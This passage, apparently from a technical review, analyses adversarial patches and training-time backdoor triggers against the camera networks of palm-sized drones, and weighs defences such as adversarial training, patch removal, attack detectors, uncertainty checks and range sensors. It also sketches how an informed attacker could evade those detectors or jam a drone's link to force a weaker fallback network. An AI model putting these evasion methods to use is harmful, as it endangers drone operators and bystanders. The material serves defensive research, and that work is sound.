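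Heavy retraining should weaken a patch much more, and Pang and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they tested the policy π0.5 with patches computed on its ancestor, its success rate was about 94%, compared with 95% for random noise. They attribute this to training having changed a large share of the ancestor's parameters, and to the policy refining its movements over several passes, which could smooth out the disturbance. The second reason looks weaker, because patches computed by Yin and colleagues kept their effect through such passes, and the success rate of π0, an earlier policy that also works this way, fell to 26% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Heavy retraining is therefore the more likely explanation, but no experiment varied it on its own.

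An attacker could respond by retraining several copies of the public network on similar images and computing one patch that works on all of them. Researchers could test both the effect of retraining and the attacker's response without flying. They would retrain PULP-Frontnet on increasing numbers of images from a new room and, at each stage, compare the loss for a patch computed on the public weights with the loss for a random pattern.

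### A trigger planted during training

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a pattern, called a trigger, and makes the network learn a wrong response to it, rather than searching for a pattern that fools a finished network. The network otherwise behaves normally. The attacker needs to be able to alter the training data or the weights, but doesn't have to compute a patch afterwards. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), one way to carry out the attack is to publish a tampered network for others to download. An attacker can therefore use public weights either to study an untampered network or to distribute a tampered one.

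*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor in a network trained on images of landing pads. The researchers extracted over 5,000 images from flight videos, then added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images and gave those images wrong labels. The trained network was right on 96.4% of clean test images and 73.3% of those with the pattern. The study names DroNet as its framework, but the network was based on VGG16, a large image classifier, and had no steering output. The researchers tested it on still images and did not use it to fly a drone.

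The drop of 23 percentage points is hard to interpret. If every image in the second test had the trigger, the network was still right on most of them. If only 30% did, as in training, it was wrong on about four in five of the triggered images. A network trained without the trigger would also have to be tested on the same chessboards to show how much of the drop comes from the backdoor and how much from clutter on the landing pad.

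*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack closer to steering, which modifies a trained driving network so that a trigger should always produce a right turn of 0.8 radians, about 46°. The trigger covers 0.64% of the image. With the 87° lens assumed earlier and a square image, a 60-centimetre poster reaches that size at about 4 metres, whereas a patch that has to fill 20% of the image width works only within 1.6 metres. A backdoored drone could be exposed for more than twice as long. But the trigger always sits in the same corner of the image, so a physical version would need training with triggers of many sizes and positions.

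An owner who retrains a downloaded network on local images can't assume that this removes a backdoor. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an early type that sits mainly in the network's last layers and fails easily after fine-tuning. Later attackers designed triggers to survive retraining for a new task, and *Deep Learning Backdoors* describes a backdoor that persists through it.

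## What defences a small drone can run

An owner can retrain a network to resist attacks. Other defences clean the image before the network processes it, check the network's output, or rely on sensors that a printed pattern can't affect. On a palm-sized drone, most of these have to share one small processor, such as GAP8, which has 512 kilobytes of main on-chip memory and no hardware for floating-point numbers. An attacker who knows which defence the drone runs can compute a patch to get round it, so tests with patches that weren't designed to do this may overstate the protection.

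### Hardening the network

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of making DroNet harder to fool with faint perturbations. In adversarial training, they attacked the trained network and then trained it further on the altered images. In distillation, they trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first one's outputs and the values in one of its inner layers. This should make the output respond less sharply to small changes in the image. Marcello gives the success rates of the optimisation attack before and after adversarial training:

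| Required change in output | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 1.0 | 89.2% | 81.3% |

Adversarial training stopped few attacks. Distillation did better in its one reported test, cutting the attack success rate from 99.9% to 61.2% at an output change of 0.25. But that was the best of five settings for how closely the second network had to imitate the inner layer. The other four gave rates between 73.5% and 99.9%, so a badly chosen setting would help little.

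These rates may understate how much both defences help, because the attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. If a defence forced the attacker to double the perturbation but every attack still succeeded, the success rate would remain 100%.

Tian and colleagues did not test either defence against patches or in flight. A patch changes a small area as strongly as the printer allows, so resistance to faint changes across the whole image may not help against it. Training on images that contain patches would be a more direct defence. *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (2021) tests this on a network that estimates the number of people in a picture. Like DroNet, this network outputs a number rather than a category.

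Randomised ablation worked better than adversarial training for crowd-counting networks. It shows the network only a random selection of an image's pixels, few of which are likely to come from a small patch. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the average error was about 37 people lower. However, the method normally combines the results of many random selections, and each needs its own run of the network. How well other robust-training methods work on these networks is an open problem, according to the paper that reported these results.

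A hardened DroNet is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed on the drone. The extra computation is done on the workstation, where adversarial training took 16.5 hours and distillation 8.5, compared with 4.1 for normal training. An attacker who has the hardened network's parameters can repeat the search on it, and Marcello notes that the optimisation attack still finds working images after adversarial training. Distillation may make this search harder, but the attacker could instead compute a patch on the original network. The distilled copy was trained to imitate that network, so the patch might well transfer.

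### Finding the patch in the image

Sharma and colleagues distinguish patch detection, which locates a patch, from patch defence, which reduces its effect on the output. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) does both, processing each image before it reaches the network. It divides the image into pieces and measures how well the pixel values in each piece predict those in neighbouring pieces. It then simplifies the most unusual pieces, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, which weakens the patch's pattern without blanking out the area.

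Without a patch, the image classifier ResNet-50 classified about 79% of images correctly. A patch cut this to 3%, and PatchBlock restored it to 66–69%, depending on the computer. PatchBlock took about 0.32 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, which is far more powerful than GAP8. In that time, a drone flying at 1.5 metres per second covers 48 centimetres. PatchBlock is faster than the two defences that Chattopadhyay and colleagues timed against it, but it still needs too much computation for a nano-drone.

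Small greyscale images would reduce the computation but also make the patch harder to find. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used image pieces 50 pixels across, and one piece would fill 16% of a PULP-Frontnet image. A 30-centimetre board 2 metres away is only about 21 pixels wide in that image. The researchers' method also relies on unusual links between colour channels, which a greyscale camera doesn't record.

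PatchBlock simplifies the most unusual parts of every image, even if it has no patch. In a plain corridor, these might be the strips of white tape that PULP-DroNet needed to get round sharp bends, so researchers would have to check that the defence doesn't make ordinary flight worse. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a person detector. There appears to be no published flight test of a patch defence on a drone's control network.

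An attacker can respond by making the patch look like part of the scene. In simulated driving scenes described in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), two defences trained to find and remove patches worked perfectly on noisy patterns but missed a mosaic that blended into the surroundings. One of them also filled in too much of the image when it removed a patch, which made objects harder to detect.

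Hiding a patch usually weakens it, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so a masking defence that forces an attacker to hide the patch may still reduce the attacker's control. This effect may be small with DroNet, because painted lines like those Boloor and colleagues used could pass for ordinary markings. A program that removed every such line would also remove what DroNet needs to steer.

### Detecting an attack inside the policy

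A detector can also look for signs of an attack in the network's internal values. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated drone that had learned by trial and error to fly round obstacles. The drone's network takes a depth image from a laser scanner and the direction and distance of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turn rate. The attack added faint digital noise to the depth image for five steps in a row, because the drone recovered from single wrong commands.

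In tests by Hickling and colleagues, the drone completed 80% of courses without an attack and 35% under attack. In both cases, an extra layer that pushed the drone away from obstacles was switched off. The researchers report a drop from 97% to 35%, but the 97% comes from flights with that layer on, so 80% is a fairer starting point.

For each decision, the detector calculates how much each of 48 internal values contributed to the turn. A second network with a memory checks these contributions for sudden changes over ten steps. The detector classified about 90% of cases correctly and added 0.02 seconds per step on the researchers' computer. An earlier version that analysed every pixel was right 80% of the time and took over 13 seconds per step.

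An accuracy of 90% is too low for a drone that stops at every alarm. The policy and the detector together take about 0.076 seconds per decision, which allows 13 decisions a second. If one normal decision in ten set off a false alarm, the drone would stop more than once a second. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but probably not to the one in a thousand expected if errors were independent, because consecutive ten-step records share nine steps.

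On GAP8, the second network's memory layer would need about 60 kilobytes at 8 bits per parameter, which might fit. Calculating the contributions would be harder, because it means tracing each decision back through part of the policy without floating-point hardware.

Hickling and colleagues computed their attack against the policy alone. An informed attacker would include the detector in the objective:

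$$\min_P \; L_{\text{output}}(P) + \lambda\, A(P)$$

Here $L_{\text{output}}$ is the distance between the network's output and the one the attacker wants, $A$ is the detector's alarm score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. A high $\lambda$ may leave the attacker with less control over the drone. The detector's value therefore depends on how much control the attacker loses by avoiding an alarm, which accuracy on ordinary attacks doesn't measure.

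*AD2* also tests its detector only against attackers who do not know about it, using driving agents in closed loop. The attacks use sound or electromagnetic waves to disturb the camera signal. The paper argues that an attacker could hardly produce waves precise enough to evade the detector. This argument offers little reassurance about patches, since a printer can reproduce a pattern much more precisely.

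### Checking the output before acting on it

A controller can limit the damage from a wrong output by relying less on the network when the network's confidence is low. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) adds this defence to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The attack was a patch on the road that looked like dirt and made the car steer out of its lane. OpenPilot's network outputs a confidence value for each lane line, which fell sharply as the car approached the patch.

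To measure uncertainty more precisely, Jiao and colleagues run the network 20 times on each image, switching off a random 20% of certain internal values each time. The total uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu_t-\bar{\mu}\right)^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{data}}$$

where $T$ is 20, $\mu_t$ is the lane position from run $t$, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average over all runs, and $\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$ is the network's own estimate of the noise in the image. When confidence falls below a threshold, the controller assumes that the lane is narrower by the amount of the uncertainty. It also goes back to the most confident of the last seven images and brakes.

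In closed-loop simulation at 20 metres per second, the patches pushed the original system 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways and the modified one 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. This is good evidence that a controller can offset much of a patch's effect, though part of the reduction may come from driving more slowly.

The stored images help only briefly. At the system's 20 images a second, seven images cover 0.35 seconds, and once seven in a row contain the patch, no clean one is left. One of the patches was 96 metres long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at full speed. A drone that processes 6 images a second could store 1.2 seconds of images in the same memory, long enough to cover many of the short exposures to a poster, but its stored images would be older.

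Running the network 20 times per image is too slow for a nano-drone. PULP-DroNet would drop from 18 images a second to less than one, and PULP-Frontnet from 48 to 2.4. Using fewer runs, or repeating only the last layers, would take less computation but measure the uncertainty less reliably.

The formula also measures disagreement between runs rather than error, so its first term is zero if a patch makes all 20 runs place the lane half a metre too far left. Jiao and colleagues used an existing attack that was not designed to keep the network's confidence high. An informed attacker would look for a patch that produces the same wrong answer in every run.

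#### Checking a remote computer

Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2023), in *Secure Deep Learning-based Distributed Intelligence on Pocket-sized Drones*, demonstrated a defence on a real Crazyflie. A laptop connected to the drone over Wi-Fi runs most of a large person-following network, and the defence checks that nobody has tampered with the laptop's results. The laptop's share of the network has eight separate branches. For each image, the drone repeats one branch chosen at random and compares its result with the laptop's, bit by bit.

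An attacker who alters a single branch has a one in eight chance of detection per image. After $n$ images, the chance of detection is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^n$$

The probability of detection passes 95% at 23 images. Cereda and colleagues state that reaching this level takes 2 seconds, which requires about 11 images a second. At 8 images a second, the best overall rate they give, it takes nearly 3 seconds. In their flight demonstration, the drone detected false data within 1 second, hovered, and resumed following the person when the attack ended.

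This check can't detect a patch, because it verifies that the laptop did the calculation correctly, and a patch corrupts the image before the calculation begins. The drone and the laptop would compute the same wrong result, so the check would pass.

The design could help an attacker who combines jamming with a patch. If the Wi-Fi link fails, the drone falls back on PULP-Frontnet, the public network that Hanfeld and colleagues' patches target. The attacker could therefore jam the link and use a patch that only has to fool PULP-Frontnet.

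Comparing the outputs of two different networks on the same image would be more useful against patches, since many patches made for one network work poorly on another. A drone running two networks of PULP-Frontnet's size on each image would process about 24 images a second. But an attacker who has both networks can compute a patch that makes them give the same wrong answer.

### Sensors that cannot see the pattern

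A range sensor measures how long light takes to return from a surface, so a pattern that fools the camera network has no comparable effect on it. Müller, Niculescu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Depth-based Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Miniaturized UAVs*, put one on a Crazyflie. The sensor measures distance in an 8 × 8 grid, 15 times a second, and is reliable up to about 2 metres. Its board weighs 2.07 grams, and the avoidance program uses 0.3% of the drone's main processor. The sensor draws 286 milliwatts, slightly more than PULP-DroNet's vision processing uses at its fastest setting.

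The drone slows down and turns when an obstacle is 0.7 to 1.4 metres ahead. Between 15 and 40 centimetres it stops and turns until the way is clear, and below 15 centimetres it flies backwards. It flew without crashing at 0.5 metres per second, including in unfamiliar rooms. At 1 metre per second the probability of a crash was below 20%.

These flights did not use the camera for navigation, but the board fits on the drone alongside the camera board. *Multi-sensory Anti-collision Design for Autonomous Nano-swarm Exploration* (2023) describes a nano-drone that combines a smaller version of PULP-DroNet with range sensors on its sides. Its range-based policy reacts when an object comes within 1 metre.

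The distance a drone needs to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ the delay before it reacts and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of one sensor reading and the deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared used earlier, this is 53 centimetres. The sensor can therefore see most obstacles in time, whatever a patch does to the collision output. What it can do about other failures depends on where the drone is going:

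| Effect of the patch | What a forward range sensor detects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed braking | the obstacle | the drone stops or turns in time |
| Wrong turn towards a wall | the wall | no crash, but the drone is off its path |
| Wrong turn into free space | nothing | the drone flies on in the wrong direction |
| Sideways or backward move towards a false goal | nothing, because it faces the wrong way | the drone may hit something |
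| False braking | no obstacle, unless the patch is on a surface ahead | the drone stays stopped |

A forward range sensor can protect a drone from hitting a wall, but it doesn't keep the drone on its route. In the earlier corridor example, the drone was about 80 centimetres from the wall along its heading after nine false images. By then the range sensor would already be slowing it and turning it away. If the same false turn happened at a junction, the sensor would detect no obstacle in the open side corridor, and the drone would enter it.

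PULP-Frontnet's control rule can move the drone left, right or backwards, and sensors on all sides would cover those movements. They could also keep the drone away from the patch. A 30-centimetre board might have to come within about 90 centimetres of PULP-Frontnet's camera for the camera to capture enough detail, and a drone that keeps 1 metre from every object would rarely let that happen. It could still follow a person at 1.3 metres.

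An informed attacker could use a larger board or exploit the avoidance rule. If the drone retreats from anything that comes too close, a person can herd it across a room with a plain sheet of cardboard and no adversarial patch.

Range sensors have blind spots too. Müller and colleagues' sensor covers an angle of about 45°. In one recording, it missed the thin metal support between the seat and backrest of an office chair and registered the gap between them as a safe passage. Letting the sensor override the camera's collision output is therefore risky. It would end many false stops, but it would also cancel correct warnings about objects only the camera can detect.

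Adversarial patches can't affect a drone that navigates by range sensors alone. In *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026), a Crazyflie avoided static and moving obstacles and reached its goal. But the planning program ran on an external computer, so the drone depended on a radio link that an attacker could jam. Three distance readings also can't identify a lane or a person.

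### Speed limits and flight boundaries

Limiting a drone to half its top speed cuts both its braking distance and its collision energy to about a quarter. But by the displacement formula given earlier, it also doubles how far a poster's false turn pushes the drone sideways.

Limiting the drone's turn rate works better against patches that try to steer it, because the heading error grows in proportion to that rate. However, the drone then can't take sharp bends quickly. A limit strict enough to stop an attack at a junction could also prevent the turn the drone's owner wanted.

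A flight boundary stops the drone at the edge of a permitted area, whatever the camera network outputs. To enforce it, the drone must know its position without relying on that network. The optical-flow sensor could estimate its position, but the errors add up over a long flight. Radio beacons avoid this, but someone has to install them first. A boundary limits how far an attacker can lead the drone, but the attacker can still misdirect it inside the area.

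### A safe stop can still end the mission

Most of these defences slow or stop the vehicle when they detect danger. Hickling and colleagues' drone stops when the detector raises an alarm, Cereda and colleagues' drone hovers, and Jiao and colleagues' car brakes. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent a crash, but it gives the attacker an easier goal, because a patch only has to look suspicious to halt the drone. The attacker may not need the network's parameters, since an unusual pattern could be enough to trigger a detector.

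Like any false stop, the halt can last until the battery runs out, which takes at most 7 minutes on a basic Crazyflie. A drone inspecting a building or searching for a person would then fail its mission, even if it landed undamaged.

Switching to a backup controller might avoid this. *AD2* suggests it for cars but leaves it to future work. Müller and colleagues' avoidance program would suit a nano-drone because it needs no camera and hardly any computing power. After an alarm, the drone could ignore the camera network for a few seconds and fly by range sensor until the patch was out of view.

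Flying without the camera would probably affect the drone little in a straight corridor. At a junction, it would have no way to choose a direction, and a person-following drone would lose track of the person. An attacker who carried the patch on a second drone could keep the alarm going, leaving the victim to wander without its camera for as long as the attacker could keep up with it.
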